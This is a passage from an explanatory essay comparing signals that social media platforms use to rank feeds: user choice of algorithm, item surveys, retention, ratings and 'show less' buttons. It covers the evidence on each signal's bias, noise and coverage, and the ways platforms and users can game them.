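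Popowski and colleagues came part of the way by showing feeds in random order. To learn about one person, a service could repeat the comparison with fresh posts on ten days. If Dana had no real preference and chose at random each time, the chance that she would pick her own feed on at least nine days is

$$P(\text{9 or 10 out of 10}) = \frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.01$$

So nine picks out of ten would be good evidence of a match, whereas six would not.

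Asking people again several weeks later would test something else, namely how much of an answer is noise. Suppose a service asks users to set a slider for how serious their feed should be, first in March and then in May, without reminding them of their earlier setting. If each setting combines a stable preference with independent noise, the correlation between the two months estimates the share of the differences between users that is stable:

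$$r = \frac{\text{variance of stable preferences}}{\text{variance of stable preferences} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, half of the variation in a single month's settings would be noise. Averaging the two months' settings would raise the stable share of the variation to 2*r*/(1 + *r*), or about 67%.

Dana might misunderstand the slider in the same way in both months, so matching answers could still be wrong. If the answers differ, the cause could be a real change in Dana's preferences rather than noise. One of Kim and colleagues' participants pointed out that people may feel liberal on some days and not on others, and Popowski and colleagues suspect that very specific preferences may be less stable than broad ones.

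The two tests are more informative together. In May, the service could show Dana unlabelled feeds built from her March description, her May description and a stranger's description of the same kind of feed. If she prefers both of her own feeds to the stranger's but likes them equally, the change in her wording probably didn't matter. If she prefers only the May feed to the stranger's, either her wants have changed or she left something important out in March. If she likes the stranger's feed as much as her own, her description added little or the system failed to follow it.

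When Dana picks between unlabelled feeds at ten at night, her choice may still reflect only her impulses. The service could also ask her the next morning which feed she wants to keep, before telling her which one was hers.

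## How algorithm choice compares with surveys and long-term use

A service that asks Dana which feed she wants to keep is running a small survey. Large platforms already survey their users, collect ratings and "show less" clicks, and record who still uses the service months later. Algorithm choice therefore has to be compared with these signals as well as with engagement.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises what staff from seven platforms and a group of researchers agreed on at a day-long workshop. It cites public evidence where possible, including leaked Facebook documents, but some of its claims rest on internal experiments that outsiders can't check. A journal version followed in 2025.

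The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people using a service than chronological order does, even over years. They also thought platforms could keep even more people by adding other signals, especially scores for the quality of posts and surveys about individual posts.

### From a few answers to every user

In an item survey, a platform shows someone a post and asks, for example, whether it was worth her time. The platform usually picks the people and posts at random. This avoids one source of bias in likes and settings, which come mostly from a small group of active users, although some people still ignore the question.

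Each user answers survey questions about very few posts, so platforms train a model to predict the missing answers. The model learns which features of the user, the post and the user's behaviour tend to go with favourable answers, then estimates how each user would answer about every post. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used such surveys.

One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and actual answers. If both follow bell curves, the chance that the model puts two random posts in the same order as people's answers is

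$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.2)}{\pi} \approx 0.56$$

A coin toss would get 50%. Some of the model's errors come from noise in the answers, which no model could predict. But the model also relies heavily on behaviour, and people who regret watching the outrage clips may behave the same way as people who enjoy them. Dana's choice of feed avoids this problem because she makes it herself.

Explicit ratings, such as stars for a film, are noisy too. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) cites older research in which only 60% of users gave an item the same rating when asked again. Asking again also improved recommendations by around 5%, perhaps because the second rating averaged out some noise.

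The wording of a survey can bias its answers. Workshop participants often answered "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. People also tend to pick 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so a "worth your time" rating barely separates good posts from passable ones. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three favourable answers in between.

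### Whether people come back

According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), company leaders care most about long-run retention, or whether people keep using the service, and value engagement as a means to it. If the reflective self decides whether to open the app, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention is closer to a considered preference than a click is.

The best evidence for this comes from tests whose short-term and long-term effects went in opposite directions. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking, including one that demoted clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. YouTube instead demoted videos it considered "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

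Such reversals seem to be unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a later workshop with 26 experts, most of whom did not see reversals as a common problem. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data suggested the same decision as two months of data. But the experts named changes to content quality as an exception, and the difference between clicks and considered preferences matters most for those changes.

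Retention is also slow to respond. Participants estimated that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size smoothly, the share visible after *t* days is

$$1 - 2^{-t/30}$$

That is about 15% after a week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. A company that runs only short tests will therefore miss most of what it could learn from retention.

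People can return to an app without valuing it. In *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Meta staff, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of a large video feed in 18 countries. After a video, they asked people one of three questions, collecting about 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each, and tested whether the answer helped predict who would return the next day.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
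|---|---|
| Behaviour and other records only | 78.0% |
| Records and "How likely or unlikely are you to return … to view more posts like this?" | 83.0% |
| Records and "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Records and "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a clear difference, and answers to it may partly reflect people's general attachment to the app. The "worth your time" result could mean that people return to feeds they don't much value. But one video may be too little to affect the next day's visit, and the question may be too easy to answer favourably.

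Platforms have continued to develop surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using random surveys that ask how well a video matches the viewer's interests to improve recommendations. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports that likes, shares and follows rose afterwards. This increase in engagement doesn't establish that people got more of what they value. Meta also acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Social Media Today, that it still needs to reduce bias in how it samples and delivers the surveys.

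### Buttons and settings that few people use

Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when it predicted what people would dislike based on when they pressed the small "X" on posts, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. So a rare signal can improve many people's feeds if a model can generalise from it.

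Algorithm choices may be harder to generalize from, since Ekstrand and colleagues could not predict individual users' choices on MovieLens. If this is typical, a platform can't learn much about the people who never choose an algorithm from the few who do.

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Making controls easier to find, or prompting people to try them, can get more people to use them. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold.

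According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 34% of people would have kept whichever setting they were given, so their settings reveal almost nothing about what they want. But 65% of the people whose counts were hidden by default switched them back on, so people do change settings when they notice and care about them.

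### An experiment with volunteers on Facebook

Platforms could also ask people about their experience over several months and use the answers to shape their feeds. In *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, Stray and Hadfield (2023) announced an experiment of this kind on Facebook, planned by Meta employees and outside researchers. The same essay, published in WIRED as *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, describes the design.

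For three months, the researchers would repeatedly survey paid volunteers about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends or getting useful advice. They would then model how the sources and topics in each person's feed related to their answers over time. Finally, they would repeat the experiment with the feed favouring posts that the model predicted would lead to the best answers.

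The second round is needed because the first can only find correlations. Someone going through a divorce might see many posts about family law and also report feeling unsupported, though the posts did not harm her. Demoting them would not help her, and a second round with a comparison group could show that.

The effects may be hard to detect. Workshop participants said that changes in ranking usually shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A simple comparison needs roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The Facebook survey's narrower subject should make effects easier to detect, as should repeated answers from the same people.

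Meta was to fund the project but not pay the outside researchers, who would write key parts of the code. Their contract guaranteed a scientific publication and let them explain publicly if the project was halted.

Stray and Hadfield expected to start the experiment in 2023. As of October 2026, no results appear to be public, and it is unclear whether the experiment took place. *Open Platform Field Experiments*, an overview from September 2026, discusses other collaborations with Meta, Twitter and Reddit but doesn't list this one among its examples.

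Good results from Stray and Hadfield's study would support surveys more than algorithm choice, because volunteers choose to take part but the researchers decide that the feed should aim for social support. Stray and Hadfield say they aren't recommending this aim to platforms, and that any survey measure could replace it.

### Letting each signal do a different job

A user's own choice could set that aim. Surveys could then correct the ranking where it misses, and behaviour could supply the detailed predictions about each post. One version, with a correction adapted from Bakhshi and colleagues, is

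$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k P_k + c(s)$$

The weights *w* come from the user's choice of algorithm, and the probabilities *P* come from past behaviour, as in an ordinary feed. The correction *c* depends on *s*, the predicted chance that the user would answer a survey about the post favourably. In Bakhshi and colleagues' system, a post gets a fixed bonus if *s* is above 0.76 and a penalty that grows as *s* falls further below 0.38. Posts in between, where the prediction is less certain, keep their score.

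Suppose Dana has chosen the original example's lower weight on replies. The survey predictions below, the bonus of 0.06, and the penalty of 0.2 × (0.38 − *s*) are all invented.

| Post | Score from her weights and behaviour | Predicted chance she'd call it worth her time | Correction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread on local housing | 0.055 | 0.80 | +0.060 | 0.115 (1st) |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.110 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.110 (2nd) |
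| Clip of a shouting match | 0.037 | 0.25 | −0.026 | 0.011 (3rd) |

The survey corrections move the housing thread above the photo, which Dana is more likely to like but less likely to find worthwhile. If replies kept their original weight, the same corrections would leave the clip in second place with 0.171, ahead of the photo's 0.150. The clip ranks last because of the weights Dana chose.

Bakhshi and colleagues spent 14 days testing their correction on a platform's existing ranking. "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, while sessions per user rose by only 0.03%. Users could not choose the weights, so the experiment tested only part of the scheme.

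The survey question also has to match the user's aim. If Dana chooses a calm feed and the platform adjusts it using her answers about how likely she is to return, the feed may gradually become more compelling instead of calmer. Asking whether a post belongs in the feed she chose would work better. If her answers keep contradicting her choice, the platform should probably point this out and let her decide what to change.

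### Gaming the signals

People who profit from a signal have reason to distort it. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups based on identity. They mainly reposted material that had already attracted high engagement. Organised groups of users can also bury posts by reporting them, so some platforms cap the effect of reports or give more weight to those from trusted users.

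A platform can distort a survey through its wording. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a change it already wants to make. Even if the change is sensible, the survey wasn't the reason for it.

Retention can be manipulated too. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a team that learns that use after seven days predicts use after 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day use rises, but it no longer predicts 60-day use. *Save, Revisit, Retain*, a paper about Pinterest's efforts to link saved posts to later visits, also lists notifications among the factors that affect whether people return.

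A platform that lets users choose their algorithm can design the menu so that every option serves the platform's own interests. Suppose it offers feeds called "Friends", "News" and "Fun", and ranks all three by watch time. Dana may choose "Friends" because she wants something calmer, but none of the options reduces the weight on watch time. The company could still claim that all its users had chosen their algorithm.

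A platform could offer its usual feed next to a bad alternative. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones a "false choice", because better designs exist. People who reject the alternative may still not like the default, as with Facebook's tests of an unranked feed.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms offer at least one algorithm designed for users' long-term value, publish the weights behind their rankings, and run experiments of at least 12 months that independent auditors check. Published weights would reveal if a platform's menu had three feeds that all ranked by watch time. The platform would still decide what counts as long-term value, but an auditor could compare its definition with what users say they value.

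Middleware lets other people offer ranking algorithms, but they have interests too. Graze, for example, lets people who make Bluesky feeds sell sponsored posts in them, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. If a feed shows too many adverts, followers can drop it without leaving Bluesky, so its maker has a reason to limit the adverts.

The ratings below are judgements based on the named evidence, and "untested" marks standards for which direct evidence is missing.

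| Signal | Low bias | Low noise | Coverage | Hard for the platform to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Poor: Milli and colleagues found that users barely preferred the tweets it selected | Good in bulk: Agan and colleagues' algorithms picked up tendencies too small to see in one person | Good: Narayanan estimates half a million videos for a regular TikTok user | Poor: Greenwood and Garg found that posts at the top got far more likes |
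| Item surveys | Mixed: Cunningham and colleagues report that wording changes the answers | Untested: the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports concerns about inconsistent answers | Mixed: Cunningham and colleagues report sparse answers and weak predictions | Poor: Cunningham and colleagues say platforms can pick convenient wording |
| Explicit ratings | Mixed: Bakhshi and colleagues cite bias in who responds and towards popular items | Poor: 60% repeated their rating in research cited by *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems* | Poor: Bakhshi and colleagues note that they are rarer than clicks | Untested |
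| "Show less" buttons | Fairly good: using them raised "worth your time" scores in a test cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Untested | Poor: Cunningham and colleagues cite 0.5% of the use of positive reactions | Untested |
| Long-term use | Mixed: clickbait eventually lowered it in a test cited by Cunningham and colleagues, but Bakhshi and colleagues found no link between worthwhile videos and next-day visits | Poor: *Save, Revisit, Retain* lists unrelated influences on return visits | Mixed: Sigerson and colleagues warn that short tests miss inactive users | Poor: Sigerson and colleagues give the example of timed notifications |
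| Algorithm choice | Untested against considered preferences | Untested: Ekstrand and colleagues did not reset people's algorithms and ask them to choose again | Poor: Cunningham and colleagues report use by a few percent at most | Poor: defaults strongly affected a similar setting in figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues |
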